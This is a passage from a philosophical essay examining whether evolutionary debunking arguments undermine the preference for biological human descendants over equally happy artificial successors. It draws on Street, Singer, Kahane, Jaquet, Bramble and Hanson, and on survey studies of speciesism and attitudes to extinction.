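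Another possibility is that selection did lead people towards moral truths. Street calls this the tracking account, and quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit's suggestion that humans evolved to respond to reasons, just as cheetahs evolved to run fast. Because the tracking account is a claim about what happened in evolution, it has to be compared with other explanations, and Street thinks that what she calls the adaptive link account is a better one. On that account, moral judgments helped our ancestors by changing how they behaved. Parents who believed that they should look after their children did look after them, so more of their children survived, whether or not the belief was true.

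The adaptive link account is simpler, because it doesn't mention moral truths at all. It is also clearer, because noticing predators obviously helps an animal survive, but it is hard to see how noticing moral truths would. And it can explain moral beliefs that many people now reject. For example, people tend to think that they may treat outsiders worse than members of their own group. Someone who rejects this belief can hardly say that it spread because it was true, but it could have spread because it led our ancestors to help relatives and people likely to return the help.

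The adaptive link account explains favoritism towards kin especially well, because Hamilton's rule has terms for relatedness, benefit and cost, but none for whether it is right to help. Street concludes that we should give up moral realism rather than most of our moral beliefs, so someone who wants to discredit only the belief in favoring kin needs a narrower argument.

### Debunking some beliefs and keeping others

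A global debunking argument targets all moral beliefs, or all of them as realists understand them, while a local one targets only some. Utilitarians can use a local argument to challenge common intuitions about family and violence, which conflict with their theory.

Peter Singer (2005), in *Ethics and Intuitions*, starts from David Hume's observation that people naturally love their own children most, then their nephews, then their cousins, and strangers least. Hume thought that people's ideas of duty follow the same order. He could not explain this order, but Singer thinks biologists can, by appealing to kin selection. If common intuitions are left over from our evolutionary history, Singer sees no clear reason to give them any authority in ethics.

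Singer also argues that the reasons people give for a moral judgment are often not what led them to it. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt told people about a brother and sister who have sex once, use two forms of contraception, and feel closer afterwards. Most people quickly said that this was wrong. They mentioned dangers such as inbreeding, which the story had ruled out, and when they ran out of reasons, many said that they just knew it was wrong. Someone may be doing the same thing if she defends choosing Future D by saying that artificial beings might not be conscious, but sticks to her choice after hearing that they are. Her lack of a further reason suggests that the intuition came first, though it doesn't show that she is wrong.

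Singer's main example concerns violence. Most people would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five, but they think it wrong to save five people by pushing a heavy man to his death. According to Cosker-Rowland (2019), in *Local Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, Singer explains this difference by noting that our ancestors could hurt one another only at close range, so humans evolved a strong reaction to pushing and hitting but none to throwing switches. Singer doesn't think evolution explains the judgment that five deaths are worse than one, since our ancestors gained nothing by caring about the deaths of strangers. In a newspaper column, *Should We Trust Our Moral Intuitions*, Singer (2007) holds that one death is a lesser tragedy than five, however it comes about.

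*The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* (de Lazari-Radek and Singer 2012) made partiality the main target. Sidgwick had despaired because it seemed to him equally rational to pursue one's own good and to pursue everyone's good, so reason can't tell us what to do when the two conflict. De Lazari-Radek and Singer use evolution to try to break this tie. Parents who think they have more reason to help their own children than strangers, just because the children are theirs, will tend to do more for their children and have more surviving offspring. Selection would therefore favor this judgment whether or not it was true. The same applies to the judgment that one should put oneself first.

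De Lazari-Radek and Singer contrast these judgments with universal benevolence, Sidgwick's principle that no individual's good matters more than anyone else's from "the point of view of the universe". Selection is unlikely to have favored parents who fed strangers' children as readily as their own. Some biologists think selection also works on whole groups, but even they expect it to produce kindness within a group and hostility towards other groups. De Lazari-Radek and Singer conclude that people must reach universal benevolence by reasoning. Our ancestors needed reason to survive, and the same capacity may also allow people to do advanced mathematics and grasp moral truths, although neither skill helped anyone have more children.

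This part of their case is weaker. *Lazari-Radek and Singer on the Objectivity of Ethics and the Unity of Practical Reason* (2015), a blog post, objects that a belief need not be true just because evolution did not directly produce it. If belief in universal benevolence is a by-product of a useful ability to reason, that explains the belief without assuming that people have discovered a truth. Cosker-Rowland thinks that a local debunker only has to say that nobody has good reason to trace universal benevolence to an off-track process, meaning one that would have produced the belief whether or not it was true.

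Guy Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, doubts that the belief that suffering is bad can survive the argument. He also thinks that de Lazari-Radek and Singer try to debunk the wrong view, rational egoism, which holds that people have reason to promote *only* their own good. Evolution probably did not favor egoism, because a pure egoist would have done badly in the small, close-knit communities where our ancestors lived. Evolution is more likely to explain why most people reject it. The weaker belief that people have some reason to promote their own good is not a suitable target either, because universal benevolence implies it, since the good of everyone includes one's own. Selection plausibly did encourage the belief that people should give *priority* to themselves and their kin.

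This correction makes the argument more relevant to the descent preference. Someone who chooses Future D need not be an egoist, because she will be long dead in either future. But she favors one group of beings over another because of their connection to people now alive, which is closer to the belief Kahane identifies.

### When an origin discredits a belief

Local debunking arguments combine a causal premise, that a particular process produced a belief, with an epistemic premise, that a belief with that kind of origin is unjustified. The causal premise alone doesn't show that a belief is unjustified, because all beliefs have causes. For example, human eyesight evolved partly because people who could see dangers such as cliffs were more likely to survive, and that origin is a reason to trust it.

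It is hard to say which origins undermine a belief. One proposal, called Insensitivity, is that a belief loses its justification if we would have held it even if it were false. Suppose an object looks blue to you, and then you learn that you have taken a pill that makes red things look blue. You would have believed the object was blue even if it were red, so its looking blue no longer justifies your belief.

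Insensitivity gives the right answer about the pill, but it is too strong a test. Cosker-Rowland gives the example of jurors who have eyewitness testimony, fingerprints and DNA evidence against a defendant. The jurors would have had the same evidence and believed the same thing if a vast conspiracy had framed an innocent person. Yet they seem justified in believing that the defendant is guilty.

This case is incomplete, because an innocent defendant would not normally have left fingerprints at the scene, so the jurors would not have believed him guilty. We can add that the defendant's enemies were ready to frame him if he did not commit the crime himself. The jurors would then have thought him guilty even if he were innocent. They still seem justified, because they have no reason to suspect that these enemies exist.

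Cosker-Rowland therefore proposes a different principle, called Good Reason to Believe Unreliable. Suppose that something seems true to us. This no longer justifies us in believing it if

- we have good reason to think that a particular process occurred and made it seem true, and
- we should think that this process would have made it seem true even if it were false.

This principle doesn't undermine the jurors' belief, because they have no good reason to believe in a conspiracy. It also doesn't undermine ordinary beliefs about the world. A brain in a vat could have all of those beliefs, but nobody has good reason to think they are one. By contrast, we have excellent evidence that evolution happened.

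Cosker-Rowland borrows an example from the philosopher Katia Vavova in which a character, Blake, is in a worse position than the jurors. As part of an experiment, Blake watches a short video, then reads data on virtual reality therapy for anxiety and finds the data convincing. Later she learns that half of the participants saw a video with hidden cues that led all of them to think the therapy works. The experimenters won't tell her which video she saw. Blake may have judged the data on its merits, but she can no longer rely on her judgment.

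Whether Blake should keep her belief depends on how likely it is that she saw the hidden cues. Suppose half of the participants who saw the ordinary video were also convinced. Then two-thirds of the convinced participants saw the cues, so Blake should think she probably did too. If the experimenters had shown the cues to only one participant in a thousand, she could keep believing that the therapy works. Likewise, the debunker needs more than a story about how evolution *might* have produced an intuition. Kahane warns that writers on this subject tend to find evolutionary explanations convincing when those explanations suit their own moral views.

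Blake's discovery does not affect people who reached the same belief in another way. If her friend Alice was not in the experiment and has read all the research on the therapy, Alice is still justified in thinking it works. So a debunking argument discredits a belief only for people who hold it because of the suspect process. Two people might both think that the world should go to biological descendants, one because it feels right and the other because of an argument. Debunking the feeling does not undermine the second person's belief unless their argument relies on it.

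Cosker-Rowland considers adding a third condition to the principle: we need independent reason to think the process irrelevant. Imagine an opponent of vaccination who tells a doctor that she believes in vaccines only because she went to medical school. This doesn't threaten the doctor's belief, since his only reason for thinking that medical schools teach myths about vaccines is that he already thinks vaccines don't work. Blake's case is different, since everyone can agree that hidden cues have nothing to do with whether a therapy works. A debunker who says that natural selection is irrelevant to the importance of kinship needs a reason that doesn't already assume kinship is unimportant.

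### The argument against the descent preference

Someone who believes that descent is a reason to choose Future D over Future S can't defend that belief by appealing to wellbeing, because wellbeing is the same in both.

1. The belief that descent is a reason to choose Future D over Future S rests on an intuition, and nothing else supports it well enough.
2. There is good reason to think that people have this intuition because kin selection gave their ancestors a tendency to favor relatives.
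3. This process would have produced the intuition even if descent were no reason to choose Future D.
4. There is good reason to think that this process has no bearing on whether descent matters, and we can see this without first deciding whether descent matters.
5. An intuition does not justify a belief if the process behind it meets the conditions in premises 2, 3 and 4.
6. So the intuition does not justify the belief that descent is a reason to choose Future D (from 2, 3, 4 and 5).
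7. So that belief is unjustified (from 1 and 6).

Premise 2 is the causal premise, and premise 5 is the stricter version of the epistemic premise. The argument can also target the belief that people have a duty to bring about Future D, or that Future D is the better world. But premise 2 is then harder to defend, at least for the belief about the better world, because selection could make a mother care for her children without making her think that a stranger should prefer them too.

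Many realists think that basic moral truths could not have been otherwise, just as two plus two could not have been five. If descent matters and could not have failed to matter, it is unclear what the phrase "even if descent were no reason" in premise 3 describes. The debunker can avoid this problem by arguing instead that kin selection completely explains the intuition without assuming that descent matters, so the fact that people have the intuition is no evidence that descent matters.

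Each premise has its critics:

| Premise | Reply |
|---|---|
| 1. Nothing else supports the belief well enough | The reasons people have to favor their families may also apply to distant descendants |
| 2. Kin selection explains the intuition | Our ancestors favored relatives they knew, so concern for distant generations may have another source |
| 3. The intuition would have arisen anyway | Whatever made it advantageous to care for kin may also make it right |
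| 4. The process has no bearing on whether descent matters | If moral truths depend on what people value, the process that shaped their values may be relevant |
| 5. An intuition with such an origin does not justify a belief | The same principle may discredit the belief that wellbeing matters, which critics of the descent preference need |

Even if the argument succeeds, the belief may still be true. Kahane complains that de Lazari-Radek and Singer sometimes write as if evolution could debunk a moral principle, when it can debunk only people's justification for believing the principle. He draws a comparison with cult members who discover that they admire their leader only because of brainwashing. They no longer have any reason to think that he is great, but he could still be great.

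The argument therefore cannot show that Future S is as good as Future D or give anyone a reason to bring Future S about. It implies that the chooser should stop treating her intuition as evidence that descent matters. She might still lean towards Future D if she thinks descent is more likely to count in a future's favor than against it. But this would be a weak reason to choose Future D over Future S+, where the artificial beings are better off. Someone who would give up 30 points of wellbeing per person for the sake of descent would need a justification that does not depend on the intuition.

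## Does kin selection explain a preference about distant generations or the whole species?

According to the debunking argument, people think descent matters because kin selection gave their ancestors a tendency to favor relatives. The evidence for that tendency is strongest for parents, children and siblings. But Future D is 300 years away, or about ten generations, and its inhabitants descend from many families. A tendency to look after one's own children may not extend to them.

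### Relatedness after ten generations

A person's relatedness to a single descendant halves with each generation, so it is (1/2)^*n* after *n* generations and 1/1024 after ten. By Hamilton's rule, selection would favor giving up one offspring to help one descendant ten generations away only if that descendant had more than 1,024 extra offspring as a result.

Selection might therefore seem bound to ignore remote descendants. But their number can grow as fast as relatedness falls. Suppose everyone has two children, and no two descendants of the same woman have children together. After *n* generations she has 2^*n* descendants, and her relatedness to all of them adds up to

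2^*n* × (1/2)^*n* = 1

| Generation | Descendants | *r* to each | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Grandchildren | 4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Great-grandchildren | 8 | 1/8 | 1 |
| Tenth generation | 1,024 | 1/1024 | 1 |

If she gave up one offspring, and each of her 1,024 descendants in the tenth generation had two more offspring as a result, the benefit weighted by relatedness would be 1,024 × 1/1024 × 2 = 2. That is more than the one offspring she gave up, so selection could in principle favor the sacrifice.

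The sum shows that low relatedness to each remote descendant is not a barrier in itself, but it doesn't show that people evolved a concern for such descendants. For that to happen, some of our ancestors must have had genes that made them care more about their tenth generation, and done something that helped it. It is hard to think what they could have done. A forager couldn't store food for 300 years, or make sure it went to her own line and not the neighbors'. The best thing she could do for remote descendants was to raise children who survived and became good parents. Selection for parental care already produces that behavior, so a separate concern for the tenth generation would have added little.

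The assumption that descendants never have children together also soon fails. A community of 1,000 people cannot contain 1,024 separate descendants. If such a community mixes freely and the woman's line survives, she eventually becomes an ancestor of everyone in it. Her descendants are then the whole community, so they are no more likely than the average member to carry her genes, and helping them means helping everyone.

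### Helping a whole species

Kin selection can't favor helping all humans equally, because relatedness measures genetic similarity beyond the population average. Suppose 600 people in a population of 1,000 carry a gene that makes each of them give up one offspring so that everyone, carriers included, has 0.01 more. Together, these sacrifices give each person 6 extra offspring, but carriers gain only 5 overall because each gave one up. The share of people carrying the gene therefore falls, even though the population grows.

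Within a species, non-carriers of a gene for self-sacrifice on behalf of the species gain on carriers in every generation. The gene would have to survive this disadvantage to become common enough that it might help the species outlast a rival.

Selection also could not have prepared people for a choice between human and artificial successors, because none of our ancestors faced one. Any strong feelings people have about this choice either evolved for other reasons or came from culture.

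The causal premise of the debunking argument is therefore less secure than the evidence about families suggests. A debunker can still say that people extend their care for close kin to remote descendants, but she needs a reason to think the preference comes from this, since it could have other sources.

### Possible sources of the preference

People may respond to cues of kinship outside the conditions in which those responses evolved. When people think of a remote descendant, they may well imagine a child. Care for children does seem to extend to animals. *Baby schema in human and animal faces induces cuteness perception* reports that children respond to baby-like features in animals' faces as well as in human ones. Some people regard their dogs and cats as "like a person", according to *Speciesism in everyday language*.

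If the preference comes from such cues, it could extend to artificial beings that provide them. A robot with a baby's face that lived with a family and needed looking after would provide more cues of kinship than a distant descendant known only from a family tree. In *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (2024), participants chose between imaginary AIs with different features. They were about 16 percentage points more likely to favor an AI with a human-like body than one with no body, while a robot-like body added only about 7 points. But a strong capacity for moral judgment added about 24 points, so participants were responding to more than looks. The experiment measured moral consideration rather than preferences about successors, and people can think that a being deserves consideration without wanting it to inherit the world.

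Hostility to outsiders could also lead to the same choice. People may think of descendants as "us" and machines as "them", in which case descent matters only as a sign of group membership. Or the preference may come from cultural norms about lineage. Many people grow up believing they ought to continue the family line, and the clan conventions that Jones describes already cover relatives with whom people share almost no extra genes.

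| Source | Why it favors Future D | What could make Future S more attractive |
|---|---|---|
| Kinship cues | People imagine descendants as children of the family | Artificial beings that look like babies and grow up in families |
| Hostility to outsiders | Descendants belong to "us" | A shared identity that includes artificial beings |
| Norms about lineage | Descendants continue the line | A custom of accepting adopted or artificial heirs |

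We can tell these sources apart by considering a choice between laboratory-made humans who descend from nobody and biological descendants who have become a different species. Someone who wants humans to keep control of the world should choose the laboratory-made humans, while someone who cares about lineage should choose the descendants. Someone who responds to kinship cues should choose whichever group seems more like family. Someone who chooses the descendants however strange they have become has the purest form of the descent preference, and norms about lineage explain that choice more easily than kinship cues do.

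### Jaquet's argument from tribalism

The philosopher François Jaquet, in *Speciesism and Tribalism*, uses hostility to outsiders in a debunking argument against speciesism, which he defines as giving more or less weight to similar interests because of species. He thinks most people are speciesists, since they would never farm severely mentally disabled humans for meat, even though some have mental capacities no greater than those of many animals. Defenders of speciesism mostly rely on the intuition that humans matter more, and Jaquet argues that this intuition comes from tribalism, an evolved tendency to favor members of one's own group.

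He draws on the philosopher Édouard Machery to describe tribalism as a three-step process. People first notice which groups matter in their surroundings. They then use markers such as language, clothing or skin color to decide who belongs. Finally, they treat outsiders differently. They generalize about them, deny them qualities such as refinement or a moral sense, and come to believe that outsiders' interests count for less.

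Almost any division into groups is enough to make people favor their own group. In an experiment by Michael Billig and Henri Tajfel, participants knew that the experimenters had divided them at random, but they still favored their own group when handing out money. They would even accept less money for their own group if this increased its lead over the other one.

Jaquet finds the same three steps in attitudes to animals. Young children in many cultures believe that humans are not animals, and it takes much schooling to change their minds. When Tendayi Viki and colleagues asked British participants to match names with words, the participants linked animal words with French names more often than with English ones. People also feel more empathy for abused animals when the species is closely related to humans. Jaquet takes this as a sign that resemblance brings an animal closer to the ingroup,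 though people may also suspect, with some reason, that a chimpanzee can suffer in more ways than an alligator.

He then gives two reasons to distrust moral beliefs that come from tribalism. The first is that tribalism evolved. Humans have lived in tribes for at least 50,000 years, people all over the world favor their own group, and even infants do. If tribalism evolved because it helped people cooperate in tribes, it would lead to true moral beliefs only by accident.

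The other reason is that tribalism has a bad record. Jaquet traces racism to it and notes that people who accept speciesist claims are more likely to accept racist, sexist and homophobic ones. In one study he cites, applicants with typically white names received 50% more interview invitations than equally qualified applicants with typically Black names. He sees much less evidence that tribalism has produced true beliefs.

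The argument from tribalism's record of errors is the more useful of the two because it can persuade someone who thinks that evolution tends to lead people towards moral truth. But the argument is weaker if tribalism has also produced true moral beliefs. It has done so if it is behind the common belief that people owe more to fellow citizens than to foreigners, and if that belief is true. The best-documented errors that Jaquet cites are also about facts, such as how well qualified an applicant is, and he admits that tribalism's effects on moral beliefs are harder to study.

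He doesn't claim that tribalism is the only cause of speciesism. In earlier work, he argued that people who love animals but eat them feel an uncomfortable conflict, known as cognitive dissonance, and relieve it by deciding that animals matter less. He proposes subtracting the confidence that each bad influence adds. If someone is 80% confident that humans matter more, and tribalism accounts for 25 percentage points of this and dissonance for 20, then 35% remains. If the two influences overlap, this method subtracts too much.

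The philosopher Shelly Kagan had suggested that speciesists are as entitled to their intuition as Peter Singer is to his view that the capacity to feel is what matters. Hopster (2019), in *The Speciesism Debate*, replies that some intuitions are more reliable than others. He considers speciesist intuitions a promising target for debunking because they usually benefit the people who have them, whether or not they are true. But he doubts that Jaquet's argument about dissonance settled the matter. Nobody knows how much of people's speciesism is due to eating meat, and the belief that Jaquet tested was not quite speciesism in Singer's sense. The tribalism argument faces a similar problem, because the evidence suggests that tribalism contributes to speciesism without showing how much.

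These criticisms don't easily apply to the descent preference. It is not self-serving in the way Hopster describes, since the chooser will be dead in either future. Jaquet also distinguishes tribalism from favoritism towards family. He says tribalism helps large groups of strangers cooperate, while beliefs about special duties to relatives probably come from kin selection.

The debunker therefore has to choose between two explanations of the descent preference. If it grew out of family feeling, she can't cite the history of racism as evidence against it and has to rely on its evolutionary origin alone. If it grew out of tribalism, she can cite that history, but she has to give up the claim that kin selection explains the preference. She could revise her causal premise to include both origins, but she would then need to show that each is a reason to distrust the preference.

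Billig and Tajfel's experiment also suggests a way to find out which origin is more important, which is to vary *k*, the artificial beings' advantage in wellbeing in Future S+. As *k* rises, a chooser who extends care for children to remote descendants might eventually switch to Future S+. Someone who wants her own group to stay ahead might like Future S+ less, because the outsiders' lead is growing.

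### How people value humans, animals and machines

If tribalism makes people rank humans above animals as soon as they notice the difference, children should do so from an early age. Wilks, Caviola and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*. In two studies with 622 participants in total, adults and children aged 5 to 9 chose whether to save humans or animals when they could not save both. The animals were dogs or pigs, and their number varied.

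Almost all adults chose one human over even 100 animals. Children often chose several dogs over one human, and many valued a dog's life as much as a human's. They valued pigs less, but most still chose ten pigs over one human. The psychologist Jared Piazza writes in *Is speciesism inevitable?*, an article for the Vegan Society, that about a third of the children could not decide between one human and one animal. *Reasoning to Justify Eating Animals Varies With Age* mentions a recent replication in Poland.

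Children this age already distinguish sharply between humans and animals, so the distinction alone doesn't seem to produce the strong ranking found in adults. Piazza concludes that people learn to be speciesists as they grow up. This is plausible but not certain, because some evolved traits appear only later in life and these studies did not include infants. Wilks and her colleagues suggest, in a passage quoted by the Association for Psychological Science, that strong speciesism may be less common in cultures where more people are vegetarian.

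The children who worked harder for relatives in Spokes and Spelke's experiment were about four and a half years old. If both results hold up, favoritism towards family may develop earlier than strong favoritism towards the human species, which would suggest that they have different causes. But the comparison is loose, because one experiment used stickers and the other imaginary deaths. The evidence for kin favoritism was also fragile.

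By adulthood, people seem to value species membership in itself. *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* reports that people give humans more protection even when the animals have greater mental capacities. This rules out the explanation that people value humans more only because humans are cleverer. But these experiments can't show whether descent matters to people, because the humans in them are both members of our species and products of human reproduction, and the animals are neither.

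Surveys about human extinction come closer to the choice between Future D and Future S. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports three surveys of participants in the United States and China. Between 66% and 70% said that extinction within the next 100 years would be bad, and between 21% and 27% said that it would be neither good nor bad. The reasons that American participants endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die.

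Future S involves none of that pain, and human progress could continue in it. Whether Future S violates the duty depends on whether artificial beings count as future generations. On average, participants still thought extinction would be bad if nobody suffered, but most of them had been imagining a catastrophe that killed everyone. The researchers did not ask whether artificial successors would make up for the loss.

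*The Psychology of Existential Risk* included a scenario in which a catastrophe left people unable to have children but killed nobody. Participants were asked which difference in badness was greater: between no catastrophe and one that affected 80% of people, or between one that affected 80% and one that affected everyone. Choosing the second implies that extinction is uniquely bad. In a British sample, 23% of those who ranked the outcomes as expected chose it when the catastrophe killed people, compared with 47% when it sterilized them. In an American sample, 19% and 29% did, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. So at least some people care about the end of humanity apart from the deaths it would involve. But, as in Scheffler's story of universal infertility, no successors of any kind remained, so the answers don't show what people thought was missing.

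People may also be reluctant to treat artificial beings as equals. In a poll by the research firm Public First, only 30% of respondents thought an AI that could feel on the same level as a human deserved equal treatment. Someone who disagreed might object to the AI because it doesn't descend from humans, because it isn't human, or because it is a machine.

None of these studies tests the effect of descent alone. To do that, researchers could describe four possible populations: human descendants, descendants who have become another species, laboratory-made humans without ancestors, and artificial beings. They would have to tell participants that all four were conscious, equally happy and equally attached to present-day culture. Without such a study, both the claim that people prefer descendants *because* they are descendants and any explanation of that preference are partly guesses.

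### Hanson's case for artificial descendants

The economist Robin Hanson uses evolution to defend artificial successors. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he says that evolution has made people fear strange and powerful rivals who live alongside them, but that selection also favors creatures that indulge their descendants, even very different ones. He regards future AIs as "literally our descendants" and concludes that anyone with an instinct to fight them is making "a huge evolutionary mistake".

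Hanson's argument depends on a broad meaning of descent. He uses "genes" for whatever shapes the behavior of a being and its descendants, and says that for at least 10,000 years most human "genes" have been cultural. People are now giving AIs tendencies to express and value things such as laughter, love, art, law and democracy. AIs will pass these tendencies on to the AIs they help build, so Hanson counts all these AIs as descendants.

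In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Hanson insists that he means the word "descendant" literally. He says that in the general theory of Darwinian selection, a thing's descendants are the similar things it caused to exist, and evolution through DNA is only a special case. He accepts that this definition also covers a novel and the pebbles knocked along by a kicked pebble. But he thinks some descendants deserve more indulgence than others, particularly if they inherit more of our features, need our support, do little harm to other descendants and are likely to spread widely. He expects advanced AIs to do well by these standards.

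The blog post *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) objects that Hanson confuses two kinds of inheritance, since AIs may inherit human culture but not human DNA. It argues that people who object to being replaced are therefore resisting a competing line of inheritance, not mistakenly attacking their own. The post adds that Hanson's definition would also count the gut bacteria that people excrete as descendants, and nobody supposes that evolution favors indulging those.

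Hanson can answer the point about bacteria, because bacteria inherit few of the features he cares about, but the point about separate lines is harder for him to answer. A gene that made people adopt infants at random would not spread, since the infants would be no more likely than average to carry it, however much they learned from the people who raised them. Evolution may have favored indulgence towards biological descendants, but that doesn't imply it favored indulgence towards everything that carries on human culture.

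Hanson also offers an analogy to someone who wants to stop people from leaving Earth because the inhabitants of space would eventually outnumber those of Earth and might attack them. Hanson thinks this would be a mistake, since the inhabitants of space would be our descendants too. But they would be *biological* descendants, so the analogy assumes what he needs to show about AIs. He also allows that some hostility might make sense for people who expect their own descendants to be less suited to space than other people's. In the case of AI, that exception could cover everyone, since nobody's biological descendants will be artificial minds.

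A broader definition of descent doesn't change what people want. One commenter on Hanson's post pointed out that many people care about having biological human descendants, and that this preference need not extend to AIs just because the word "descendants" can cover both. Another doubted that people care much about descendants as such, and thought they were attached instead to particular people and to traits that humans share. Hanson's argument should appeal most to those who want human culture to survive, but that wish is separate from the preference for biological descendants.

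The step from what evolution favors to what is worth wanting is weaker still. People want sex, food, friends and children rather than genetic fitness itself. These things used to go along with leaving more offspring, and people still want them when they don't. Couples use contraception without thinking they have failed at something. A man who could father hundreds of children through sperm banks with little effort usually doesn't feel obliged to try. He may be making an evolutionary mistake in Hanson's sense, but he isn't overlooking anything he has reason to care about. Parents would still love a child whose DNA doctors had replaced to cure a disease, even if little of the parents' own DNA was left.

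Hanson also thinks that a good successor must be able to adapt. Daniel Faggella, who interviewed him for *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, reports his warning that humanity is losing this ability and that something more adaptive is likely to replace the present world order. He may be right, and a successor that soon died out would be a poor one. But the ability to spread doesn't guarantee that a successor is valuable. Male lions that kill other males' cubs leave more offspring, and nobody would want humanity's successors to imitate them for that reason.

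Treating AI development as a form of evolution may also hide the decisions people make. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2025), in *Engineering and Responsibility*, rejects biological metaphors for engineered systems because engineers have a different kind of responsibility for what they make. She is criticizing talk of "co-evolution" between humans and AI, but her point also applies to Hanson. The makers of artificial successors would decide whether to make them at all and, unlike parents, would specify much of what they were like.

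Part of Hanson's argument survives these objections. If people oppose artificial successors only because the idea sets off an old fear of rival groups, they should ask whether that fear is warranted here. Future S contains no conflict, and its artificial beings threaten no one. People who notice this may stop being afraid and become indifferent between the two futures. But Hanson's argument gives people no reason to change their minds if they were never afraid and want their distant descendants to inherit the world.

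## Does the debunking argument also undermine its impartial rivals?

Someone who stops believing that descent matters doesn't thereby acquire a reason to prefer Future S+ to Future D. She might just stop caring which of them comes about. To judge that Future S+ is better because its artificial beings have better lives, she needs at least these beliefs:

- Some experiences are good or bad for whoever has them. Pain, for example, is bad.
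- One being's good counts as much as another's, whoever their ancestors were.
- A future with more wellbeing is better than one with less, even if different beings live in it.

The belief that everyone's good counts equally is universal benevolence, the principle that de Lazari-Radek and Singer took from Sidgwick. The belief about futures with more wellbeing is close to Shiller's Future Beneficence Principle. Natural selection may have shaped these beliefs too. If that influence discredits them, a debunker who rejects the descent preference also loses her reason for choosing Future S+.

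### Kahane's dilemma

Kahane raises this problem for de Lazari-Radek and Singer, who use evolution to discredit partiality while keeping universal benevolence. He has doubts about their evolutionary claims, but argues that even if the claims are true, they would discredit more than partiality.

Universal benevolence requires people to give everyone's good equal weight but doesn't specify what anyone's good consists of. De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that it is "empty of content" until someone adds an account of wellbeing. Nearly all the accounts that utilitarians have favored include the belief that suffering is bad. But evolution explains that belief at least as easily as favoritism towards kin. Kahane quotes Street, who asks us to imagine an animal that enjoyed the feeling of its bones breaking and sought it out; such an animal would leave few descendants. This explanation requires no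 speculation about how our ancestors lived, and Kahane thinks it would be hard to find a serious evolutionary theorist who rejected it.

So if an evolutionary explanation is enough to discredit the belief in partiality, it also discredits the belief that suffering is bad, and if it isn't enough, it discredits neither. A debunker who accepted that it was enough could be sure that the artificial beings in Future S+ count as much as anyone, yet have no idea whether it is better for them to be happy or miserable.

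De Lazari-Radek and Singer anticipated part of this worry. They say that if every theory of wellbeing has a debunking explanation, nobody can prefer one theory because it alone escapes debunking. Kahane takes them to mean that people can then go back to their other reasons for preferring a theory, and he objects that debunking takes those reasons away. In his example, brainwashed cult members should not go back to arguing about what makes their leader great.

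Some theories of wellbeing might escape the debunking argument, because selection is unlikely to have favored the belief that the best life is one of celibate communion with God or of ascetic philosophical thought. A utilitarian could build a theory on such a belief, but she would have to deny that suffering is bad in itself. On her view, the extra happiness in Future S+ would not make it better unless the artificial beings also prayed or philosophized more. Kahane expects de Lazari-Radek and Singer to reject this theory, as he would. But he points out that their only plausible ground would be an intuition that suffering must be bad, and Singer has criticized people for relying on intuition in this way for much of his career.

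Denying that evolution explains the belief about suffering would also weaken the case against partiality. A mother who thought she should put her child's good first, but didn't think hunger and injury were bad for the child, would not have kept it alive. The belief in partiality could help our ancestors only together with ordinary beliefs about wellbeing, so Kahane concludes that selection must have favored them together.

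A debunker might say instead that reason independently confirms that suffering is bad, but many people would say that it also confirms their duties to their children. She could answer that these people only think they are reasoning, though a skeptic could say the same about her belief that suffering is bad. If she can show that partiality is a mistake without mentioning evolution, she doesn't need the debunking argument. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* similarly calls the selective use of debunking "unstable in both directions", since whatever undermines common-sense morality would also undermine impartial utilitarianism, and whatever protects one protects the other.

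### Is pain a special case?

Someone who burns her hand seems to notice directly that the pain is bad, without inferring it from a theory. Kahane replies that she is aware of being in pain and of what it is like, and that she could be aware of both even if evolution alone produced her belief that the pain is bad. If its badness is an objective moral truth, as de Lazari-Radek and Singer think, it is hard to see how she could observe it by looking inward. Selection would also have disposed her to believe that pain is bad whenever she feels it, so she can't easily tell whether she is observing its badness or just following that disposition.

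Bramble (2017), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments and Our Shared Hatred of Pain*, questions the evolutionary explanation of our belief that pain is bad. An animal that hates pain already has a strong motive to avoid it. Believing that pain is bad would add little, and might do harm if it made the animal focus on immediate relief and neglect its young. So selection probably didn't favor the belief directly. The debunker can reply that the belief is a by-product of the hatred, which selection favored because it kept animals away from injury.

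Bramble then asks why injury hurts. The debunker assumes that injuries were painful from the start, and that animals that hated pain did better. But perhaps the earliest animals all hated pain but didn't feel it when they were injured. If mutation made a few of them feel pain when injured, they would have avoided injury and left more offspring. Evolution would then have made use of an existing hatred of pain, and something else would have to explain that hatred. Bramble suggests that pain really is bad, and that even simple animals can't help responding to this.

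He admits that the debunking explanation would succeed if the hatred of pain and the painfulness of injury evolved together. He finds this implausible because, if pain existed only so that animals would hate it, any feeling could have served that purpose, whereas actual pain seems to deserve hatred.

This is a weak reason to prefer Bramble's account. If selection had made animals hate some feeling, that feeling might well seem to them to deserve hatred. His account also requires that animals hated pain before hating it was useful, and that they did so in response to a moral truth. Neither assumption is necessary if pain and the hatred of it evolved together.

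Part of Bramble's defense also works for partiality. Parents who love their children already have a strong motive to feed them, so the belief that they *ought* to favor them might have added little. In both cases, the debunker has to say that selection favored a feeling and that the belief grew out of it. The rest of Bramble's defense is harder to apply to partiality, since it is difficult to imagine animals loving their young before doing so was useful. If he is right about the history of pain, the belief that pain is bad is safer from debunking than the belief in favoring kin. But he has defended only the belief that pain is bad for whoever feels it, not the further claim that the pain of other beings 300 years from now gives anyone alive today a reason to act.

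### Where impartial concern comes from

Universal benevolence may also have a suspect origin. According to Cosker-Rowland, Kahane's *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011) and a 2014 paper by Katia Vavova both treat impartial concern as a reasoned extension of care for kin. For example, people might begin by caring about their own children's pain, notice that other children's pain is no different, and conclude that it matters too. If the starting point has nothing to do with the truth, careful reasoning from it won't help. Kahane concludes that debunking arguments, if they work at all, lead to a "truly radical revision" of what people value.

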